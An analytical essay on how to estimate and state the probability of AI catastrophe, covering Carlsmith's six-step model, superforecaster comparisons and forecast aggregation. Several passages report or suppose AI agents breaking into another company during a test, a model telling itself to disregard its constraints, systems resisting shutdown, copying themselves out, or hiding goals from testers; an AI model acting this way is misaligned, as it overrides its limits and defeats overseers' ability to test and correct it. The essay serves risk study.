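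*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, unusually combines a story about extinction with a detailed timetable. It describes AI taking over AI research and has two endings, in one of which nearly everyone dies. The project later compared the timetable with events and found that progress had been slower than predicted. For people who share its view of the danger, this changes the date more than the conclusion. If AI advanced at two thirds of the predicted speed, for example, a development expected in two years would take three. Critics can fairly reply that if slow progress only ever delays the timetable, it can never count as evidence against the story, so the project should say how slow progress would have to be before it doubted the ending too.

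A public record can also show that one person was both right and wrong about the same technology. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks its writer's predictions for the year. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, including on the hardest problem, which satisfied the low-end prediction. But AI hadn't yet fulfilled a high-end prediction that it would turn a one-paragraph request into a text adventure with ten hours of excellent play.

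### From progress to catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe depends on how capable AI will become and what such AI would do to people. The records above mostly test forecasts of capability. Correcting those forecasts would change many skeptics' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 only a little. The skeptics in the 2023 follow-up already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields of thought by then. Raising that to 100% would increase their risk estimate by only about a ninth, if everything else stayed the same.

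Earlier arrival of human-level AI could raise the risk because it leaves less time to prepare. The XPT's superforecasters gave extinction a higher chance when they assumed human-level AI by 2070. Forecasters who underestimated recent progress therefore have good reason to raise their estimates. They have no comparable reason to adopt a figure like 20%, which depends on a much more pessimistic view of what happens after capable AI arrives.

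The records are far less informative about that later stage. Hinton overestimated AI's effect on radiologists, while the forecasters in Epoch AI's survey underestimated both revenue and the help that AI could give someone building a weapon. These errors run in different directions, so a reader can't correct for a consistent bias. Trend extrapolation, which beat most individuals in the XPT, is useless here because it would forecast no extinction every year and be right until an extinction happened.

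Forecasts of smaller disasters, such as LEAP's harm event, could test part of this judgment. Panels could ask many such questions every year, about deaths, stolen weapons designs, failed shutdowns and how quickly governments respond. After a decade, readers would know which forecasters understand how AI causes harm and how well people contain it, but not whether that understanding extends to a system much more capable than any they had seen.

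## What would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and how likely is each step?

A single figure such as 10% is hard to check. A forecaster can help by listing the events that would lead to a catastrophe and giving each one a probability. People whose totals differ can then find the event they disagree about, and forecasters can revise one probability when new evidence appears without changing the others.

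The steps depend on who or what causes the harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* separates misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. A misuse disaster requires an attacker, an AI that supplies an ability the attacker lacks, the materials for a weapon, and defences that fail. Loss of control to misaligned AI requires systems with harmful goals and the means to act on them, but no person has to want a disaster. Systemic risks, such as a slow concentration of power, don't require any person or machine to intend the outcome. The best-known calculations cover only loss of control, so their totals leave out misuse and systemic risks.

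### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides the danger into six steps that would all have to happen by 2070. The probability it gives for each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

First, it must become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems must also be able to make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith gave this a 65% chance, based on his own forecast of AI progress, and encouraged readers with different forecasts to use their own figure.

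Developers must also have strong incentives to build such systems, and he put the chance of that at 80%. He thought many jobs would require an AI that can plan, or would at least go much better with one. His main doubt was that collections of specialised tools might do the same work without any of them forming plans of their own.

Carlsmith gave 40% to the next step, which is about alignment: it must be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but look good enough to release. Developers train systems by rewarding good behaviour, and can't directly see or set the goals that result. But Carlsmith thought they might get a long way by training against any power-seeking they can observe and by limiting what a system can do. Tests should also catch many faults before release, unless the system hides them. It would have a reason to do that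 only if it cared about being released, and the deception would have to go undetected.

Some of the released systems must then seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave this a 65% chance. He expected smaller failures to come first, so people would have to see those failures and still not do enough.

After that, the damage must grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%). Finally, this loss must be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation (95%). Someone who expects the AI systems to create a good world themselves could reject this last step, but Carlsmith doubted that intelligence alone would lead machines to adopt good goals.

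Multiplying the six probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he left the figures for the steps unchanged. Modest changes to those figures can double the total. For example, raising both of the 40% steps to 57% brings it to 10.4%.

The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so small differences at each step can change the result a lot. Six steps at 90% give a total of 53%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 50% give 1.6%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The estimate is therefore still imprecise, though dividing it into steps shows where the imprecision comes from.

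### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of the same six steps, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports the results.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
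| Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 58% |
| Power-seeking AI causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree about the chance that AI does very serious damage. Multiplying the first four rows gives about 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. But once AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith thinks there is a 38% chance that the disaster becomes an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' figures imply only 2%. Nearly all of the gap between their totals comes from how likely they think people are to contain a large disaster. LEAP's forecasters disagreed about much the same thing.

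Part of the remaining gap reflects a disagreement about ethics. Carlsmith points out that forecasting can't settle whether a world run by AI would be a catastrophe. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for that step, the product of their probabilities would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%, still only a tenth of his.

When the superforecasters estimated the overall probability directly, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their median estimates for the steps. The two numbers didn't have to match, because the medians for separate steps can come from different people. Dividing the question into steps may also have lowered their answer.

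### Do long chains push the answer down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the "multiple stage fallacy". Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the idea to criticise a blogger who calls himself Bentham's Bulldog. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger listed five ways in which humanity could escape. He gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that better methods do so if ordinary training fails, 60% that people shut down dangerous systems after a near miss, and 20% that the systems couldn't defeat humanity anyway. All five must fail for a catastrophe, so his total was

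0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 2.6%.

The fallacy Yudkowsky describes has three parts. People don't adjust their estimates for later steps enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened, they assign moderate probabilities to steps they know little about, and they overlook other routes to the same result.

Updating too little can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks that governments and companies are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. Each of three failures has a 20% chance if they are competent and an 80% chance if they are not. Considered alone, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But the first failure is evidence of incompetence, which raises the chance of the second to 68%, and a second failure raises the chance of the third to 76%. The correct total is 26%, about twice as high. Estimates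 for Carlsmith's steps could contain the same error, because a world that ignored warnings until the damage reached a trillion dollars probably wouldn't respond well to emergencies.

Moderate numbers can also push an estimate up. Harms gives the example of someone who thinks humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and who vaguely assigns a 99% chance to each year. Although 99% sounds optimistic, it implies a 63% risk of doom. The direction of the bias depends on whether catastrophe or survival requires the long chain of steps. If there are six steps, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 1.6% when catastrophe requires all six and 98.4% when survival does.

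Some of Carlsmith's reviewers think he chose the wrong outcome for his chain of steps. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that he asks how people might avoid a catastrophe, when they need to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Many things may have to go right to reach that state, and the worried participants in the 2023 debate said the same about avoiding extinction.

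In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that assessing a claim without breaking it into steps can also mislead, because it can hide how many things must be true at once. He also tried a shorter version with three steps, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't distort his answer, since he already knew the result of the longer version.

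Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the same three steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He and Carlsmith therefore disagree much more about how likely the steps are than about the method. Soares expects the dangerous abilities to arrive suddenly, because better thinking can achieve things that more thinking can't. He says he could do far more with 100,000 hours from trained software engineers than with a million hours from six-year-olds. Carlsmith found this example fairly convincing but pointed out that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved gradually. If AI also improves gradually, serious failures should appear while people can still stop them, but if it improves in jumps, people may not recover from the first one.

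The other routes to a catastrophe are easier to deal with, because their probabilities can be added to the total. Carlsmith thought that power-seeking AI could also cause a catastrophe in ways that don't fit all six steps, and would have raised his total by a percentage point or two to cover them. He left out misuse. Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse a separate 8% chance, about three times his 2.6% for misaligned AI. His combined estimate is about 10% if the two dangers rarely occur together, so readers who see only the 2.6% miss most of the risk he believes in.

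### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive AI. By their definition, humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. A world in which AI governs but leaves people free in their private lives counts as survival.

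They describe four ways of surviving, and explain how each could fail:

- **Technical plateau.** Science never produces AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. This could fail because AI helps to improve AI, or because millions of systems with roughly human abilities would be dangerous even without superintelligence.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research into more powerful AI. Each company and country would still be tempted to continue, and the ban would have to last for thousands of years.
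- **Alignment.** AI becomes extremely powerful but has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity. It would still compete with people for scarce resources and might resist their attempts to control it. If some systems simply ignored people, companies would go on to build ones that were more useful.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable AI systems that want to destroy them. Human inspectors and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and new abilities can appear before anyone has developed protection against them.

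Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the risk is the four chances of failure multiplied together. The table shows example success rates from Cappelen and his colleagues, each of which assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
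| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Expects most from alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Expects most from a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the strong optimist is only about three times as likely to survive as the pessimist (99.99% versus 34.4%).

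They conclude that most reasonable estimates of the risk will be at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must also give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working to keep the total risk from going above 5%. Skeptics therefore have to explain which safeguard they rely on and why they trust it so much.

The method overestimates the risk if it leaves out a way to survive, whereas Carlsmith's underestimates it if it leaves out a route to disaster. If the moderate optimist thought of a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working, the risk would fall from 6.25% to about 3%. The four safeguards are also broad enough that someone could divide oversight into monitoring, restricted access and emergency shutdown, give each a moderate chance of working, and get a much lower total risk.

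Their time frame of a few thousand years also makes a large difference. If oversight has a one in 10,000 chance of failing each year, its chance of failing at some point is about 0.4% from 2026 to 2070 but 26% over 3,000 years. Their argument that oversight will probably fail eventually could therefore be right even if this century's risk is low. Their totals also can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%.

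### How recent evidence affects the early steps

AI progress has made the first two of Carlsmith's steps more likely than they looked in 2021. By 2026, AI systems were producing new mathematical results, and companies had strong incentives to sell systems that act for their users. The Los Angeles Times reports that people began using AI agents in 2026 to compare insurance plans, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, although the agents still made mistakes. This use of agents weakens Carlsmith's suggestion that specialised tools without plans of their own might perform most tasks.

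But even if both steps are certain, Carlsmith's other numbers give a total of only 9.9%. Progress in AI can raise his estimate further only if it also makes the later steps more likely. It probably does to some extent, because his optimism about alignment rested partly on researchers having until 2070 to work on it. If powerful systems arrive by 2030, researchers will have had about nine years from the date of his report instead of 49.

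The evidence on alignment has become more worrying. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 OpenAI agents that were being tested on how far AI would go to solve a problem. Two months later OpenAI disclosed more misaligned behaviour, including an unreleased model telling itself to "disregard its normal constraints", Scripps News reported. The Los Angeles Times describes a sharp rise in loss-of-control incidents in 2026 and says research has found that AI systems tend to seek power, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

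These cases show that a leading developer can build very capable systems without making them reliably respect limits. They are good evidence for Carlsmith's step about alignment, so a reader who started from his 40% should now raise that estimate. It is hard to say by how much, partly because an increase in incidents could reflect more agents in use and closer monitoring. Reports of incidents per million hours of use would help separate these causes.

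The same cases are much weaker evidence that AI seeks power over people. OpenAI's agents broke into another company while working on a task people had given them. An AI that breaks rules to finish its task may stop when the task is done, whereas the AI in Carlsmith's later steps keeps gathering power and resists removal. The damage was also far less than a trillion dollars. Nobody misused the agents in this incident, although a criminal could presumably direct similar agents at a target he chose.

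The 2026 International AI Safety Report concludes that today's systems can't make humanity lose control. The July attack is consistent with this, since agents can break into a company without being able to keep control of anything for long. The conclusion is reassuring about existing models, but it isn't much evidence about the models companies will build by 2070. Some abilities that existing models lack, such as hiding what they do, also seem to be improving, judging by Anthropic's prospectus and Jacob Coxon's remark that models now notice when people are testing them.

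If models can tell a test from real use, good test results become weaker evidence that they are safe. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release unless a system deceived its testers, so the trend toward models recognizing tests removes some of his reasons for optimism. Other safeguards have worked better. OpenAI paused some of its training and cancelled a release after finding faults, and outside evaluators discovered new weaknesses in its systems. Each discovery shows that a safeguard failed and that someone caught the failure, so we can't judge whether AI is becoming safer by counting discoveries.

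### Could AI do physical harm?

An AI or its user would need a weapon to kill people on a large scale. Eric Xing, the Carnegie Mellon professor who asks for a chain of physical evidence, told CNN that making a virus from a design is like building a Lego model without instructions. In the Scripps News report, he said the parts must come together in the right order and at the right temperature, and one misplaced piece can make the whole thing collapse. He said that if this were easy, drug design would be too.

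Xing also pointed out that instructions for chemical weapons are already freely available online. He argued that attacks remain rare because laws and police control the materials. This is strong evidence that information alone isn't enough to carry out an attack. But an AI can help someone correct mistakes, which a document can't do, so it might reduce the skill an attacker needs even though it doesn't make restricted materials easier to buy.

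His obstacles affect misuse and loss of control differently. A terrorist who uses AI can do the physical work, already has money and perhaps a laboratory, and mainly lacks knowledge. A rogue AI might have the knowledge, but it would have to find people or machines to do the physical work. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a clever enough system could trick someone into making and releasing a virus, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Nate Soares thinks it might not need a person if it could use an automated laboratory.

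Nuclear weapons have similar protection. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute notes that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet, and that someone had to carry Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, inside on a USB drive. But the worm did get in, and an AI that could persuade or deceive an employee might use the same route. The separation makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, and launching a missile would take much more than damaging equipment.

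Soares thinks a sufficiently advanced AI could build its own weapons from almost nothing. He also worries about robots that can build factories, power plants and more robots, because an AI that controlled them would no longer need people. Nobody has yet built a robot workforce that reproduces itself, and Elon Musk's Optimus robot has repeatedly missed its announced dates for reaching consumers.

Killing everyone is harder than killing many people, as some skeptics argued in the 2023 debate, so Xing's obstacles lower the chance of extinction more than the chance of a smaller catastrophe. Misuse is more likely to cause a smaller catastrophe because few attackers want to kill everyone, including themselves. A misaligned AI doesn't have that reason to stop short of killing everyone. Soares argues that it could wipe out humanity without any hatred, by turning the world into something more useful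 for running computers.

### Would people respond in time?

Governments reacted in 2026, mostly with modest measures. The Los Angeles Times reports that California passed one law setting up a system for independent organisations to check AI models and another creating a registry of AI auditors. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid developing superintelligence until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

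Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the likelier ways to get a lasting ban, if AI clearly caused it and no small change to the system could have prevented it. The Hugging Face attack met the first condition but perhaps not the second. OpenAI promised to monitor its agents more closely, and anyone who thinks this will work has little reason to want a ban. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the Three Mile Island accident had a lasting effect on nuclear power in the United States although it injured nobody. But no government has banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year.

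For an accident to prompt a ban on AI, it has to be large enough to change minds but small enough that people can still act. Cappelen and his colleagues therefore raise the possibility that preventing one disaster could make a worse one more likely. For example, if a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030, nobody may demand a ban, and ten years later a more powerful system could get past the same measure and destroy humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, but they think safety groups should prepare to use an accident or a near miss to win stronger rules.

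Agreement about the danger has become more common. Dario Amodei is quoted as saying in a 2024 interview that industry could yield to the state in an emergency, but "Right now, we don't have an emergency." By September 2026 he was calling for the industry to coordinate its pace, although competition still makes that hard.

### If AI is a normal technology

The best case for a low estimate is that people will have many chances to interrupt the steps leading to a catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue similarly in "AI as Normal Technology", where they expect AI to spread slowly through society and ordinary controls to contain its failures. A new model may be ready in months, but a hospital, bank or electricity company must still test it, train staff, meet legal requirements and decide who will pay if something goes wrong. Important systems are usually the slowest to change because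 mistakes in them do so much damage.

This slow spread affects several steps in Carlsmith's chain. AI can do little damage through systems it doesn't control, and organisations tend to give a new tool more authority only after it has worked well in less important jobs. The first failures are therefore small, and companies, insurers and regulators respond before the next one. Optimists told the Los Angeles Times that predictions of disaster from nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug mostly didn't come true because people fixed problems as they appeared. They also said that even a very powerful AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would give the authorities a chance to intervene.

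People can hold this view and still expect AI to become extremely capable. Someone could be certain that powerful planning AI will arrive, that companies will build it and that it will be hard to align. If they then used the superforecasters' 25% for a trillion dollars of damage and 5% for that damage growing into a permanent loss of human power, the risk would be only 1.25%, even if every such loss were a catastrophe. The estimate is low mostly because of the later steps, so impressive new models alone aren't a good reason to abandon this view.

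The argument also applies to misuse. A criminal who gets a weapon design from a chatbot must still buy materials, avoid the police and overcome public health defences. Governments can strengthen each of these barriers without knowing how to align an AI, and doing so would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

The argument is weakest where it compares AI with earlier technologies. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to stop it. It might behave well for years after its release because openly seeking power would be too risky, then change its behaviour once its chances improved. Gradual testing is much less effective at catching this kind of delayed change than at catching random faults.

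The July attack also shows that slow adoption doesn't protect against everything. The agents were taking part in a test at OpenAI, so caution at banks or hospitals could not have held them back. If companies use their best models to build better ones, the most dangerous systems may spend their first months inside the company that developed them, where new methods can spread in days. Slow adoption in the wider economy would then offer too little protection to support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

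Several kinds of evidence would count against their position. One would be organisations giving AI control of weapons, payments or power grids soon after it became available, without making sure that people could overrule it. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that people already delegate some decisions about whom to kill in war. Another would be the same type of failure recurring on a larger scale after developers said they had fixed it. It would be more serious still if an AI copied itself outside a laboratory, obtained money or computers, and kept running for weeks while people tried to shut it down. For misuse, the clearest warning would be an untrained person making a dangerous pathogen with help from AI that a search engine couldn't have provided.

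Evidence could also strengthen their position. If the use of AI agents grew a hundredfold over the next few years while the worst incidents stayed about as harmful as they were in 2026, controls would be keeping up. That would be a reason to lower the probabilities for trillion-dollar damage and every later step. The evidence would be more convincing if investigators also had good ways to detect systems that were hiding their goals.

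## What should a calibrated estimate contain?

There have been no AI catastrophes, so nobody can check a probability of one against past cases. But a forecaster can state the probability in a way that lets readers know what it covers, see where they disagree, and tell whether later events count for or against it. Readers can't do any of this with a bare "10% p(doom)".

### What the number covers

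An estimate needs a defined event and a date. Otherwise, two people can agree on a number while expecting different disasters at different times. Readers also need to know what makes the risk grow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how to pace AI development, separates the "state hazard" of having a model of a given ability in the world from the "step hazard" of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard builds up over time, so 1% a month is about 11% a year, while step hazard builds up with each new generation of models. A forecaster who mainly fears step hazard should therefore give a lower figure for 2030 if they expect two more generations by then rather than six.

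A forecaster should state the pace of progress and level of safeguards they assume, because leaving these out can hide a difference of more than a factor of ten. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between AI companies. Starting from the AI Futures Project's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, it calculates a 5.8% chance if the companies follow a common rule. Starting from 25%, it calculates 3.8% under the same rule. Both starting figures are assumptions, so the results aren't evidence of how large the risk is. But in this model, coordination between the companies changes the result more than the choice between the two starting figures does.

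Forecasters should also say whether their estimate assumes that very powerful AI will arrive. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) distinguish p(doom) from p(doom|TAI), the chance of extinction if "transformative" AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

Misuse and loss of control need separate figures because they call for different remedies and forecasters often leave one out. Growiec and Prettner, for example, concentrate on AI takeover and acknowledge that accidents and misuse would raise the total risk. But adding the figures can count some disasters twice. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated "weapons and cyberattacks" separately from "dangerous capabilities", although an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both. If a forecaster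 gives misuse 4%, loss of control 7% and a disaster involving both 1%, the total is 4 + 7 − 1 = 10%.

### What the number is based on

A range can mislead readers if the forecaster doesn't explain what it means. In the same survey, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the survey measured the panel's average opinion. It doesn't mean that the risk almost certainly lies between 17% and 26%. Asking ten times as many experts would make the interval narrower, even if they knew no more about AI. According to the survey's notes, its figures summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies.

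An individual forecaster can give a more useful range by saying where they expect their estimate to be after, say, a year of full-time study. A forecaster who says "10%, but a year's study could easily take me to 2% or 25%" tells readers how much the 10% could change.

An estimate should also include the main steps of its reasoning and identify the weakest, meaning the one with little evidence behind it and a large effect on the total. Otherwise, a critic can only accept or reject the whole number. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, suggests finding the weakest step through sensitivity analysis, in which the forecaster varies one input and sees how much the result changes. If the result hardly changes, a mistake in that input matters little.

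An estimator's interests and forecasting record help readers decide how much weight to give the judgment. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks people who build or fund the AI systems, and describes the mark as an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty. This is a good practice, but it should extend to everyone. Campaigners who raise money to prevent extinction and critics who have built careers on calling the danger hype also have interests. The people who compiled the list may have one too, since it accompanies a book on AI and human extinction.

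Finally, forecasters should say in advance what would raise or lower their figure, and by how much. This stops them from treating every new event as confirmation. It also exposes the common mistake of naming only developments that would raise the estimate. If an AI escaping its developers' control would raise it, then years in which AI could have escaped but didn't must lower it, at least slightly.

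### Counting on people to react

A forecast that assumes present policy answers a different question from one that counts on people reacting to warnings. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies change nothing. She also sees a 75% chance that a frightening but survivable accident comes first, and an 80% chance that people then respond well enough to cut the risk to 4%. The chance of a warning followed by a good response is 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, so her overall estimate is

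0.60 × 4% + 0.40 × 20% = 10.4%.

She could honestly tell one reporter 20% and another 10%, and they might then describe her as two people who disagree.

The 20% is more useful to a legislator deciding whether to act, because it is the risk if nothing is done, while the 10.4% is more useful to someone who can't influence the response, such as an insurer. A legislator would be wrong to treat the 10.4% as a reason to wait, since it is lower only because the forecaster expects legislators to act. If they all waited, the risk would rise back towards 20%.

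The difference also affects how people should judge the forecast later. If governments introduce strict rules and ten years pass without a catastrophe, this doesn't show that 20% was too high, because the forecast assumed there would be no new rules. The rules may have worked, or the danger may have been small all along, and the forecaster needs other evidence to tell which.

A calibrated estimate should state which safeguards it assumes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did this well by asking experts for estimates with and without new safeguards. Even with practical safeguards, the experts gave each of the 24 risks a more than 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Many calculations don't state their assumption about safeguards. Jackson and colleagues point out that most AI risk models show a likely attack on fixed defences, although real defenders adapt and attackers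 change their tactics in response. These models could therefore overstate or understate the risk, depending on whether defenders or attackers adapt faster.

### Combining several people's estimates

Suppose five forecasters give the same event chances of 0.4%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 13.3% and their median is 5%. A less familiar method is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

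(0.00402 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0473.

Converting this back to a probability, 0.0473/1.0473, gives about 4.5%. Someone could summarize the same five people's estimates as a 13% or a 4.5% risk without making an arithmetic error.

The mean is right for a reader who thinks one of the five has the correct probability but has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it with the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%, when the reader doesn't know which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. But *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains that random errors bias the mean towards 50%, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who believes 1% can carelessly answer 6%, but can't answer −4%. The median avoids this bias, and the geometric mean of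 odds arguably does too.

The median is the best choice for describing a typical forecaster, but it ignores how extreme the others are. The geometric mean of odds treats the five as sources of evidence to combine and judges differences by ratio, so moving from 0.4% to 1% counts as much as moving from 28% to 50%. This makes it very sensitive to tiny answers:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
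|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.3% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest answer becomes 0.0004% | 13.2% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Highest answer becomes 90% | 21.3% | 5% | 6.8% |

If the forecaster with the lowest estimate divides it by a thousand, the geometric mean of odds falls by almost three quarters. This is a serious weakness when estimating the risk of AI catastrophe, because people are especially bad at estimating very small probabilities, and their answers change greatly with the format of the question.

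An extreme estimate deserves more weight if the person giving it has evidence the others lack, such as unpublished test results, and can explain how that evidence leads to the number. It deserves less if the person misread the question, had a different event in mind or typed 0 to mean "very unlikely". Automatically dropping the highest and lowest answers isn't neutral when answers are this lopsided. In the example, it cuts the mean from 13.3% to 5.3%.

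Some forecasters go further and push the combined figure towards 0% or 100%, a practice called extremizing. The rationale is that forecasters may know different things. If five people each have a different good reason to think a disaster unlikely, someone who knew all five reasons should be more confident than any of them. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In practice, whoever does the calculation has to choose the amount, and *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives this as a reason for doubt. Raising the combined odds to the power of 1.5 reduces the 4.5% to 1%, and squaring them reduces it to 0.2%. A group that mostly puts the risk of AI catastrophe below 50% would look less worried purely because of this choice. The case for extremizing is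 also weak here, because people who think about AI risk have mostly read the same arguments.

When forecasters rely on the same sources, their average looks more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 forecasters are each typically off by 5 percentage points for their own reasons, and all are another 5 points too high because they learned from the same essays. Averaging their answers reduces the individual errors to about half a point but leaves the shared error at 5 points. The shared error doesn't make the answers differ, so someone who looked only at the differences between them would report a margin of error of about one point. To detect the shared error, organisers have to ask forecasters what they read and whose estimates they had seen before answering.

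### How engineers estimate rare disasters

Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened because they know a lot about its parts. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to calculate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system.

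An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Suppose a reactor has two emergency cooling pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But if both pumps run on one power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing all cooling is about 1.1 in 1,000, or 11 times as high. An event tree then combines this figure with the others. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the containment building fails 1 time in 10, the chance of a major release is about one in nine million per year. (These numbers are made up, but real analyses use the same arithmetic.)

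Engineers get many of the inputs by counting, since thousands of pumps and valves have been tested and repaired. Where they lack data, they use expert elicitation, in which specialists study the same evidence, give estimates with ranges, discuss their reasons and revise their estimates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this method for power plants, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes.

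Aviation has even stricter numerical limits. A critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer could confirm this by flying one test aircraft. Engineers have to calculate the failure rate from the reliability of the parts and the backups, and the DO-178 standard requires them to document every stage of the software's development. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) finds that safety-critical industries combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain failures.

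These methods assume that engineers can list in advance how a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption fits AI poorly, because language models work in open-ended settings, have opaque decision processes and can fail in ways that hide their mistakes. AI also has an equivalent of the shared power supply. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at avoiding detection too, so one improvement can make several steps of an attack easier. Most AI risk models treat the steps as independent. Accounting for the links quickly becomes a lot of work, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45.

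### Attempts to do the same for AI

Researchers have made the most progress on cyberattacks, where there are records of past cases and a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of attack using the six-step method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). For each type, they estimated the number of attackers without AI, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. They then asked how these figures would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular test problems. To produce a range of yearly losses, they used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and combines the values into a loss for the year.

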